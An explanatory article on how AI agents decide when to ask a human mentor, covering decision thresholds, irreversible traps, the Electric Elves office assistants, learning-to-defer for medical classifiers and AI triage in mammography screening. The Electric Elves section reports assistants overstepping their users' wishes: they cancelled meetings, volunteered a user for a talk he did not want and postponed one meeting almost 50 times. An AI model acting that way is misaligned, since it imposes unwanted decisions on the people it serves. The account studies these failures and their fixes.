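# Pessimistic agents, mentor deference and asking for help under uncertainty

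## Acting, asking and the cost of a mistake

An artificial agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a scheduling assistant, a delivery robot and a language model with access to someone's email. Such an agent often cannot tell in advance what an action will do. It can then act anyway, hold back, or turn to a mentor who may know better, usually a person but sometimes another program that its designers trust. Researchers also call mentors advisors, experts, demonstrators or supervisors. A query is a single request to the mentor, and an agent defers when it lets the mentor choose the action. Pessimistic agents judge each action by the worst outcome that the evidence leaves open. Mentors are especially important to them because a pessimistic agent on its own may find no action acceptable.

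Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses the field's standard vocabulary. At each time step the agent selects an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing each action, either outright or with some probability, given everything that has happened so far. A world-model is a hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow which actions. Many of these agents start with a probability for each world-model and revise it as observations come in. The revised probabilities are the agent's posterior.

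The simplest environments in wide use are Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a table of probabilities for moving from one state to another. By definition, the next state depends only on the current state and action. In noughts and crosses, for example, the position on the board determines what can happen next, regardless of the order of the earlier moves.

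### What a question is worth

Only some kinds of uncertainty are a reason to ask. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, while nothing settles the toss before the coin lands. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called epistemic, and uncertainty from chance is called aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the difference may not matter to an agent that must decide at once. It does matter when the agent can refuse, delay, or act to find out more.

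However, *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares physicists' usage with that of machine-learning researchers, the latter usually have in mind uncertainty about a model's parameters, which more training data would reduce. Asking a mentor instead adds one person's knowledge of one case. If a coin has already landed under somebody's hand, the agent can't see the result, but a person who peeked knows it. So the practical test is whether this particular mentor knows something that the agent does not.

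Now for the basic decision. Suppose that a right action earns 10 and a wrong one loses 50, and let p be the probability that the agent's preferred action is wrong. Acting is worth, on average,

10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p.

Asking a question subtracts 2 from the payoff and always gets the right answer, so asking is worth 8 whatever p is. Asking is better when 8 > 10 − 60p, which means p > 1/30, so an agent that is 96 per cent sure should still ask.

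By the same calculation, the agent has no reason to ask when the uncertainty is due to chance alone. If the mentor cannot predict the outcome any better than the agent, asking leaves the probability of error unchanged and reduces the agent's expected value by 2. More generally, if the answer lowers the probability of error from p to q, asking is worth 8 − 60q, and the agent should ask only when p − q is greater than 1 in 30.

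With a gain G, a loss L and a price c for the question, the threshold is c / (G + L). Holding the gain at 10:

| Loss from a wrong action | Price of a question | Ask when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 in 15 (13.3%) |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1 in 120 (0.8%) |
| 50 | 2 | 1 in 30 (3.3%) |
| 50 | 6 | 1 in 10 (10%) |
| 500 | 2 | 1 in 255 (0.4%) |

Tripling the penalty for asking triples the threshold. Raising the loss from 50 to 500 divides the threshold by 8.5. As the loss grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero, and the agent asks about almost everything unless its evidence is extremely good. The agent can also do nothing, which is worth 0 in this example. An agent with nobody to ask should therefore act only when p is below 1 in 6, and an agent should never ask if the penalty for asking is more than 10, because doing nothing would be better.

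Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied this reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated from a message's text the probability that the user wanted its help, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead, whichever had the highest expected utility. This rule gives two thresholds for w, the probability that the user wants the service. With the numbers used above, acting is worth 60w − 50. Asking first is worth 10w − 2, because asking loses 2 whatever the answer and gains 10 only if the user says yes. The agent should therefore do nothing when w is below 20 per cent, ask when it is between 20 and 96 per cent, and act when it is above 96 per cent.

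Horvitz stressed that these thresholds shift with circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, so the program needs more confidence before it acts. Users in a hurry lose more when the program doesn't provide a service they want, so the threshold is lower.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the calculation to agents built on large language models, which often receive vague instructions. Their method weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. They tested it on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, and found that it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 utility points when questions demanded a lot of effort. They also criticize existing methods because a fixed confidence threshold must be retuned for each task.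 The table above illustrates the problem, since the right threshold for a loss of 5 is more than thirty times the one for a loss of 500.

This all assumes that the agent has a sensible value for p, which is a large assumption. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an image classifier that wrongly labelled a picture "stone wall" with a stated certainty of 87.63 per cent. If that figure were accurate, the chance of error would be about 12.4 per cent. The classifier would have asked with a loss of 50, but with a loss of 5, where the threshold is 13.3 per cent, it would have acted and made the mistake.

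### Heaven or Hell

An agent can learn its error rates by trial if it can make up for its errors later. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) contains an early version of a puzzle that shows what happens when it can't. The agent must output 0 or 1. In one possible environment, 0 leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 at every step, and 1 leads to hell, with a reward of 0 at every step. In the other environment, the two outputs are swapped. The agent can't find out beforehand which environment it is in, and after the first output, learning comes too late to help.

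An agent that knew its environment would collect a reward of T over T steps. If an agent does not know its environment, then whatever it picks, there is an environment in which it collects nothing. Randomizing does not help much. If the agent outputs 0 with probability r, it loses (1 − r)T on average in one environment and rT in the other, and the larger of these is at least T/2. More computing power or a better learning rule would not help, because the agent has no information about which environment it is in.

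The standard measure of such losses is regret, the gap between what some reference policy would have achieved and what the agent achieved. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, takes the best possible policy as the reference. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, take the mentor's policy instead:

Regret(T) = expected total reward of the mentor over T steps − expected total reward of the agent over T steps,

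where both start from the same state and each then lives with the consequences of its own choices. The choice of reference matters. Low regret against a mediocre mentor guarantees only mediocre results.

Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than T, so that regret per step goes to zero. If regret grows like the square root of T, an agent has lost 100 after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 a step, and 1,000 after a million steps, or 0.001 a step. It keeps making mistakes, but less and less often. In the version of the puzzle that Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell", an agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1, and its regret per step never falls. Kosoy calls a state a trap if regret must grow in proportion to time once the agent has entered it.

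Learning theorists have mostly avoided this problem. Some assume that the agent can recover from every state, or that someone resets it at intervals. Others compare the agent with the best it could still do from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell is doing perfectly well, since all actions there are equally good. Hutter himself proposed in 2000 to count the wrong first choice as one error instead of T lost rewards, because nobody should take too much blame for a decision made in ignorance. That seems a reasonable way to judge the agent, but it doesn't help anyone who has to live with the outcome.

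Twenty years later, Hutter co-authored a paper showing how bad this can get. In it, Cohen and colleagues consider agents that are certain to approach optimal behaviour, by the forgiving standard, in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never rule out that some neglected course of action is better, so it has to keep trying everything. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true environment offers no way to secure near-maximal reward forever, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could no longer destroy itself if it tried, which they call incapacitated.

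An agent that avoids whatever it has never tried can still fall behind its mentor. If the puzzle had a third action that led to a safe reward of 0.5 forever, a cautious agent could stay out of Hell, but its regret against a mentor who goes to Heaven would still grow by 0.5 at every step. A better suggestion is to train the agent in a laboratory or a simulator, where mistakes are harmless. Kosoy answers that a simulation may not capture all the intricacies of the physical world, and Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations once it leaves the laboratory.

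The agent therefore needs knowledge from outside. Designers can try to write it down in advance, but Kosoy notes that human knowledge is complex, hard to formalize and partly intuitive. This favours keeping a person available for the agent to ask. A mentor can tell the agent about an action it has never taken. In Heaven or Hell a single query is enough, and at even odds it is worth about half of all the reward the agent could ever collect. Larger environments keep presenting new choices, so the agent also needs a way to recognize which ones call for a query. Kosoy proves guarantees for such settings, as do Plaut and colleagues, under conditions on the mentor and the environment.

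### Information, decisions and permission

"Asking for help" can mean several things that are easy to confuse. An agent may ask for information and then make its own choice. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) discusses a toy example by Abel and colleagues, in which an agent can kill three people, bake them a cake, or ask a companion which of the two is ethical. Asking reveals the rewards and leaves the other two actions open. The agent learns to ask first and then do whatever earns the reward, even if that is killing. The outcome depends on whether the answer is true and how the agent uses it.

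When an agent requests a decision, the mentor makes the choice. In Kosoy's design, the agent can delegate as one of its actions. The mentor then acts on the environment directly, and the agent observes the mentor's action and the resulting state. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent queries the mentor and receives the action that the mentor's policy prescribes for the current input. The agent doesn't need to understand why the action is right. The mentor must be able to do the task, as the backup driver in a self-driving car must be able to drive.

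When an agent asks for permission, it has already picked an action, and the person can only approve or refuse it. LookOut did this when it offered to create an appointment and waited for a "yes", a "sure" or a "do it". A refusal averts the loss of 50 but does not reveal what the agent should have done instead. In the running example, a request for permission is therefore worth 8 − 10p, while a request for a decision is worth 8 regardless of p. Giving permission is often less work than doing the task, but it is also easy to approve a request without reading it. In that case, asking prevents no errors and still lowers the agent's payoff.

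We can compare agents that ask for help by when they ask, what their design guarantees, how large the penalty for asking is, and what the design assumes about the mentor. The agent in the first calculation asks when its chance of error is above 1 in 30. Its design guarantees an average of at least 8 per decision, with a penalty of 2 per question. This assumes that the mentor always has the right answer and that the penalty does not rise as the agent asks more questions.

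## Electric Elves: office assistants that handed decisions back to people

Programs that weigh the inconvenience of asking a question against the risk of a mistake are usually designed on the assumption that someone will answer. In 2000 a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) built office assistants that could not rely on this, because their users were often away from their desks. The system, Electric Elves, gave each member of the group an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. According to ISI's project website, *Electric Elves*, the system began running around the clock on June 1, 2000. Friday rescheduled meetings when its user was running late, ordered lunch, volunteered its user for research presentations and posted the user's location on a web page. It contacted people through a dialog box on their workstations,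 by mobile phone, or on a handheld computer with a GPS receiver.

The user usually knew better than Friday whether she would make it to a meeting, but constant questions would have defeated the purpose of having an assistant. Researchers call this the problem of adjustable autonomy, where an agent varies how much it decides for itself and hands particular decisions to someone else. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the group first got this wrong and what they did about it.

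### Two decision trees and a time-out

The group began with a method from an earlier meeting scheduler called CAP. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether she wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program, C4.5, turned each set of answers into a decision tree, a branching series of tests that leads to a decision. Friday used one tree to choose the action and the other to decide whether to ask the user.

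Early tests went well. But when the second tree sent a decision to the user, Friday waited indefinitely for her answer, while her colleagues sat in the meeting room without any word. The group therefore added a time limit, so that Friday would act on its own if the user had not answered within five minutes.

This helped, but round-the-clock use still produced what Scerri and colleagues call "dramatic failures". Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralized from its training examples. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose. Another Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, again after a time-out. The AI Incident Database now lists the case as *Incident 44*, "Machine Personal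 Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms".

The time limit made Friday act on the very decisions that its own rule had marked as unsuitable for it. The 50 delays had a different cause. Friday applied a learned rule correctly each time, but its design did not account for the growing nuisance to everybody else. Scerri and colleagues concede that C4.5 might eventually have learned all the exceptions, given a very large amount of training data. Collecting that data would presumably have meant many more cancelled meetings.

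### Planning for silence

The replacement makes a plan in advance in case nobody answers. Scerri and colleagues call this plan a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of handovers that can also include changes to the group's arrangements, such as delaying the meeting. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide before the agent does. A D in the sequence stands for a delay or another change that allows more time.

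The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision would be, how soon the user is likely to answer, what waiting costs the others, and what a delay costs and gains. If Friday asks at time 0 and takes the decision back at time T, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q(user) − W(t)] dt + [1 − F(T)] [Q(agent) − W(T)].

Here Q is the expected quality of a decision, W(t) is the total loss from waiting until t, p(t) is the probability density of an answer at t, and F(T) is the probability of an answer by T. The integral covers cases where the user answers by T, and the second term covers the rest.

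Suppose a meeting should start at 3.00 and the user has not appeared. Friday must tell the others whether to expect her. As in the earlier example, a right announcement is worth 10 and a wrong one −50. Friday would be right 80 per cent of the time, so its own decision is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. The user would always be right, so her decision is worth 10, and there is an even chance that she answers at the end of every five minutes. Asking her does not reduce the payoff, but keeping the others waiting does, by a total of 1 for the first five minutes, 2 for the next five, 4 for the five after that, and so on, doubling until the hour is up.

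If Friday asks and then waits however long the answer takes, each five-minute period of waiting subtracts twice as much as the one before but is half as likely to be needed. Each of the twelve periods therefore subtracts 1 on average, so the plan's expected value is about 10 − 12 = −2, which is no better than deciding at once.

Friday does better if it can take the decision back. Waiting another five minutes gives an even chance of replacing a decision worth −2 with one worth 10, an average gain of 6, so Friday should wait as long as the loss from those five minutes of delay is less than 6. It should wait 15 minutes and then decide, which is worth 7/8 × 10 − 1/8 × 2 − 3 = 5.5, where 3 is the loss from the delay.

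Now suppose the others will also accept one 15-minute delay, at a total penalty of 2, and return to their desks in the meantime. The best plan is to ask, wait five minutes, announce the delay, and keep waiting for an answer until the others have been back for 15 minutes.

| Plan | Average value | How often Friday decides |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | −2 | Always |
| Ask and wait as long as it takes | −2 | Never |
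| Ask, wait 5 minutes, decide | 3 | 1 in 2 |
| Ask, wait 15 minutes, decide | 5.5 | 1 in 8 |
| Ask, wait 5 minutes, delay the meeting by 15, wait up to 15 more, decide | 7.7 | 1 in 128 |

The right time limit depends on how good Friday's own guess is. If Friday is right only half the time, its decision is worth −20. A five-minute limit, which the first design used for everything, is then worth −6, while a 20-minute limit is worth 4.1.

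How fast the cost of waiting grows also matters. If every five minutes cost 1, Friday should never take the decision back, since 1 is always less than 6. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if the chance of an answer stays constant and the cost does not accelerate, an agent that was right to ask should go on waiting, so a single handover is best. They also show that a delay is most useful when the chance of a prompt answer is neither very high nor very low, because extra time makes little difference if the user is about to answer anyway or can't be reached.

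### From a plan to a policy

A fixed plan goes out of date when the user leaves her office, so the group turned the problem into a Markov decision process. Each state records, among other things, the time, the user's location, whether she has answered, and the meeting's current status. Friday can ask, wait, delay or cancel the meeting, or announce that the user will or won't attend. It earns reward if the meeting takes place, and more if the user is there. It loses reward for keeping people waiting, for rescheduling, and for contacting the user, and it loses more for a phone message than for a dialog box. The penalty for a fourth delay is infinite, which prevents a repeat of the 50 postponements.

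A standard algorithm, value iteration, then finds the best action in each of 2,800 states per meeting by repeatedly updating each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. In one of the resulting policies, Friday asks, waits, and then, in some situations, announces a 15-minute delay on its own.

The group estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer at their workstations and an hour on the handheld. In their model, for a small meeting with the user in her office, asking her first and deciding later was worth 41.9, compared with 14.8 for letting the agent Friday decide immediately and −277 for waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting at which an absent user would only have listened, asking first was worth 14.6, the same as not asking.

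As the value placed on colleagues' time rose, Friday's policy at first asked in more situations and then in fewer. Friday can act alone when that value is low because its mistakes do little harm. When the value is very high, waiting for an answer wastes too much of their time, so Friday decides for itself even though its decision may be poor. Raising the stakes would make an agent ask more if its mentor answered at once, but it can have the opposite effect when the agent has to wait.

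Users could also overrule the calculation. Some forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask them in certain situations. The algorithm then looked for the best policy that obeyed these rules.

### Seven months in one office

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Some users had fewer than 20 meetings and others more than 250. For most users, about half of their meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of these changes on their own. The agents also held auctions to choose speakers for research meetings, each bidding according to whether its user was able and willing to speak. The software settled five of the seven auctions, and people settled the other two.

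Scerri and colleagues report that the new design never repeated the earlier catastrophic errors. Its remaining mistakes were typically no worse than asking a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a before-and-after comparison in one office, and the counts measure how often Friday acted alone, not how often it was right. USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001) describes how Tambe and his group, who built the system, tested it on themselves. Some of them started arriving a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't conclude that they were late and delay the meeting.

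The auctions' costs and bidding patterns hardly varied from week to week, so the group could replace the elaborate decision process with a three-line program that waited for the human team leader and then decided itself. Replaying the logs of three auctions showed that the short program would have closed them within hours of when the original did. However, in simulations with random mixtures of decision-makers and rapidly growing waiting costs, the best strategy handed over the decision more than once in 70 per cent of cases.

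### Interruptions and levels of automation

Friday's calculation dealt mainly with the people who were waiting. At Microsoft Research, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), worked out the cost to the person at the other end. Their rule is to interrupt when

(value of telling the user now) − (expected cost of interrupting her) > 0.

Alerting her now saves the value the message would lose before she next checks her messages. The harm of interrupting her depends on what she is doing, which the program has to infer from her calendar, her typing and the sounds in her office. Suppose a message loses 0.5 units of value per minute and she would otherwise see it in 20 minutes, so an alert saves 10 units. An interruption does 3 units of harm if she is browsing and 15 if she is writing. If she is equally likely to be doing either, the expected harm is 9, and the program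 should alert her. If there is a 75 per cent chance that she is writing, the expected harm rises to 12, and the message should wait.

Horvitz and colleagues built the rule into a version of Priorities, a program that ranked incoming email by urgency. In one test, the program's urgency scores for 200 messages correlated at 0.9 with the scores one of the three researchers gave by hand. This supports the program's estimates of urgency, at least for one person's mail, but it does not test whether the program could recognize a bad moment to interrupt.

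Scerri and colleagues object that LookOut, Horvitz's scheduling assistant, made no allowance for a user who fails to answer in time. This is a little unfair, because Horvitz had LookOut wait for a period that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then make an apologetic gesture and disappear. LookOut could treat silence as a no because an unanswered offer left the user no worse off. When Friday got no answer, people were still waiting in a meeting room, so it could not simply drop the question.

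In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave designers of such systems four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level of automation, which is how control is divided between person and machine. *What to Automate* (2013) explains that designers have traditionally fixed these levels in advance, although a pilot can adjust an autopilot at any time. Electric Elves left part of this choice to the software. Friday always gathered information automatically, but its authority to choose an action could change several times during one meeting.

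Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed judging automation by its effects on people, including complacency and loss of skill. Friday's reward function has no term for either. A user who lets Friday handle every delay may lose track of her own calendar, and her answers to its questions may then get worse.

### What Friday took for granted

Friday's policy was optimal only for the figures its designers supplied. Small changes to the costs made little difference near the values in use, but elsewhere they could change the policy dramatically. The group's analysis also assumed that a user who had been silent for 40 minutes was just as likely to answer in the next minute as one who had just received the question. They considered this a reasonable approximation for people on the move. But a long silence can mean the message never arrived, in which case waiting is worth less than in the model.

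The model also treats each decision separately. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that a user who is sent many decisions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly. This problem matters more in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004), which extends these strategies to many drones and a few people.

Finally, the designers assumed that every answer was correct. If a user asked for another 15 minutes, Friday assumed that she would arrive in 15 minutes. If the user in the example above is right only 90 per cent of the time, her answer is worth 4 instead of 10, and Friday should wait only 10 minutes before deciding. Without a delay to the meeting, the value of the best plan falls from 5.5 to 0.5.

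## Medical screening: passing the hard cases to a clinician

Unlike Friday's designers, people who build programs to read medical scans can't treat every human answer as correct, because biopsies and later check-ups show how often clinicians are wrong. These programs are classifiers, which assign each scan to a class such as "cancer" or "no cancer". A classifier can decide a case itself or refer it to a clinician, who then acts as its mentor. This is the simplest form of deference, because each case needs only one answer, and that answer doesn't affect which scan comes next.

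### Chow's rule

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the classic rule for when to refer a case. The rule applies the threshold from the first section, c / (G + L), to a classifier. If an error has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of d, the model should refer a case when the probability of its top class is below 1 − d.

With d = 0.1, the penalty for a referral is a tenth of the penalty for an error. The model keeps a scan if its confidence is 93 per cent, because the expected penalty for keeping it is 0.07, which is less than the 0.1 for referring it. It refers a scan if its confidence is 85 per cent, because the expected penalty for keeping it would be 0.15.

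In screening, a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds the loss from rejecting the case. Suppose a missed cancer has a loss of 10, a false alarm 1 and a referral 0.1. If the probability of cancer is q, the expected loss is 10q for clearing the patient and 1 − q for raising the alarm. Both are above 0.1 when q is between 1 and 90 per cent, so the model should refer scans in that range. If both errors had a loss of 1, it would refer only between 10 and 90 per cent, and it would clear a woman with a 5 per cent chance of cancer without anyone looking at her scan.

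*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

Designers can limit how many cases the model refers instead of penalizing each referral. This approach, known as selective prediction, trades coverage, the share of cases the model keeps, against the error rate on those cases. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and is 99 per cent sure of 600, 90 per cent sure of 300 and 60 per cent sure of the last 100. If these figures are accurate, it makes 6 + 30 + 40 = 76 errors at full coverage, a rate of 7.6 per cent. Referring the last 100 scans lowers the rate to 4 per cent at 90 per cent coverage, and referring 400 lowers it to 1 per cent at 60 per cent coverage.

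However, these error rates don't include the clinician's errors. If she is right about only half of the 100 hardest scans, she makes 50 errors where the model would have made 40, and the patients would have been better off without the referral.

### Learning from the clinician's mistakes

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, which trains the referral rule on the clinician's errors as well as the model's. Their example is a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send these cases to a doctor, but the doctor may be even worse at them. Suppose the model is 80 per cent likely to be right and the doctor 70 per cent. With d = 0.1, Chow's rule refers the case because 80 per cent is below the 90 per cent threshold, and the chance of an error rises from 20 to 30 per cent.

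| Model right | Clinician right | Chow's rule, d = 0.1 | Choice with the fewest errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | Refer | Keep |
| 80% | 95% | Refer | Refer |
| 95% | 90% | Keep | Keep |
| 95% | 99% | Keep | Refer |

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss that the system should minimize as

L = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ].

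Here x is the scan, y is its true class, h(x) is the model's answer and m is the clinician's answer. The referral rule r(x) is 1 if the model refers the case and 0 if it keeps it, and 1{...} is 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. L is the error rate of the model and clinician together. The best rule refers a scan whenever the clinician is at least as likely as the model to classify it correctly.

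Referrals also take up the clinician's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) accounts for this by adding a fixed penalty to every referral. If the penalty is 0.05, the model should keep the last case in the table, because the clinician's advantage is only 4 percentage points. Madras and colleagues prove that rules with a constant penalty for referral, like Chow's, are the special case of learning to defer in which the clinician's expected loss is the same on every case. This would be true, for example, if she never made a mistake.

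Training a model directly on L is hard. Developers usually train models by making many small adjustments, but L counts errors, and a small adjustment usually changes no decision, so L stays the same. They therefore minimize a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it leads to the same decisions as minimizing L, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

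Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "refer" as one more class. The model divides a total score of 1 among the classes and the referral option, and its loss on a training case is

−log s(y) − 1{m = y} · log s(refer),

where s(y) is the score of the true class. The second term rewards a high referral score, but only on cases the clinician got right. In the melanoma example, the scores that minimize the average loss are 0.8/1.7 for the model's preferred answer, 0.2/1.7 for the other answer and 0.7/1.7 for referral, or about 47, 12 and 41 per cent. The model's preferred answer has the highest score, so it keeps the case, as it should.

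An inconsistent surrogate loss can fail badly. When Mozannar and Sontag adapted the earlier loss from Madras and colleagues to an image-recognition benchmark, the model learned never to refer a case. Its training loss kept falling towards zero while the simulated expert's stayed constant, so keeping a case always appeared to give the lower loss. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee good results in practice either, because real data and models are limited.

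Referral can also make a system less fair, even when the mentor is fair. In Mozannar and Sontag's test on offensive tweets, the classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets at a rate 22.6 percentage points higher for African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was only 3 points for the simulated mentor, but it grew to 44.9 points for the whole system when a standard confidence-based method chose which tweets to refer.

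### CoDoC

Hospitals often can't retrain their diagnostic software, because of regulation or because someone else owns it. A team mostly from Google and DeepMind designed CoDoC, a referral system for this situation, and published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. The preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), describes it as a wrapper around an existing model. CoDoC doesn't use the scans. For each past case, it needs only the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, established by a biopsy, for example.

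CoDoC uses these records to estimate how accurate the model and the clinician are at each score. It refers new cases at scores where the clinician does better, typically in the middle of the range. Cancers are rare in screening, so a handful of cases could shift the referral boundaries a long way. To limit this, CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. This method worked no better than searching directly for the best thresholds when there were many past cases, but it did better when data was scarce.

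The main test used old mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two radiologists read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. This double reading caught 67.6 per cent of the cancers that biopsies confirmed within 39 months, and correctly cleared 96.1 per cent of the other women. CoDoC, referring some cases to the same double reading, would have caught 68.3 per cent and cleared 96.9 per cent, with 0.7 readings per case instead of 2.1. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25 per cent fall in false positives, but these rates imply a fall of about 20 per cent.

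They also claim that CoDoC would have been more accurate than double reading if it had referred 15 per cent of the scans to a single radiologist. This is generous, because their own table shows that this version catches only 64.4 per cent of cancers. It raises fewer false alarms than double reading but misses more cancers.

The tuberculosis results show when referral can't help. On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems but not the two most accurate, which were much better than the radiologists. To find out whether a better rule would have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC train on the test cases and choose up to ten ranges of scores to refer, but it still gained almost nothing. The radiologists may still have been right about some scans that the software got wrong, but CoDoC could not identify those scans from the confidence score.

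The research did not affect any patient's care. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) call it "purely theoretical" in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* because it used only historical records.

### Referral in screening programmes

Screening programmes have since reported results from using simpler forms of referral with real patients. The largest randomized trial so far, MASAI in Sweden, assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported or standard double reading. In the AI-supported group, software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*. The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard double reading, and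 had 44.2 per cent less reading to do.

Nearly all of this saving came from dropping second readings. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of scans went to a single radiologist, an average of 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2. To check for missed cancers, the researchers counted those diagnosed between screening rounds. ICT&health gives 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the difference was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that fewer readings led to more missed cancers.

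A radiologist still looked at every woman's scan in MASAI. First author Jessie Gommers points to this in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* when she says the trial does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

A smaller trial went further by letting a system clear low-risk scans without any radiologist and send the rest to two radiologists with AI support. Researchers compared this with standard double reading, using both methods on the mammograms of 31,301 women. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the system cleared about two-thirds of scans and raised cancer detection by 15 per cent, but also increased recalls for further tests by almost 15 per cent. Leaving scans unread cannot uncover extra cancers, so the gain must have come from the AI support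 on the remaining third. The trial shows that the combination can work, but the system could have wrongly cleared some cancers despite the higher overall detection rate.

Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, report that in a retrospective study from Norway, AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70 per cent while missing 2.7 per cent of the cancers that screening had found.

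Most large programmes are more cautious. Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, describes a trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites in which software replaces the second radiologist but not the first. Regulation and liability may partly explain this caution. Health Education England's *Factors affecting confidence in AI during CRDM* treats triage that leaves patients without human review as autonomous AI, and therefore as high-risk.

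In both MASAI and the smaller trial, the software sorted scans by estimated risk of cancer. This is closer to Chow's rule than to learning to defer, because a scan's route does not depend on whether radiologists read scans of that kind well. The trials are good evidence for AI-supported screening, but they do not test the main idea behind CoDoC.

### What referral assumes about the clinician

Learning to defer relies on clinicians behaving as they did in the training data. Madras and colleagues model the decision-maker as a fixed black box, and Mozannar and Sontag assume that the expert's error rates stay the same. In one test of this assumption, CoDoC improved on every individual radiologist in the English data, including those whose readings it had not trained on. But these radiologists all worked in the same screening programme in the same period. New equipment or a change in staff could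 make the learned rule wrong. The hospital might not notice for a long time, because nobody records what a clinician would have said about the cases the model keeps, and establishing who had cancer in the English data took 39 months of follow-up. Researchers have begun to work on mentors who change, for example in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026).

A second assumption is that clinicians judge a case equally well whether or not a model has referred it. Referred cases are harder than average to begin with. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, a simulated person based on crowdworkers' labels got 95.2 per cent of all images right. The model kept 51.7 per cent of the images and got 99.2 per cent of those right. The combined accuracy was 96.3 per cent, which implies that the person got only 93 per cent of the referred images right. A learned rule can allow for this lower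 accuracy because it estimates the clinician's accuracy case by case.

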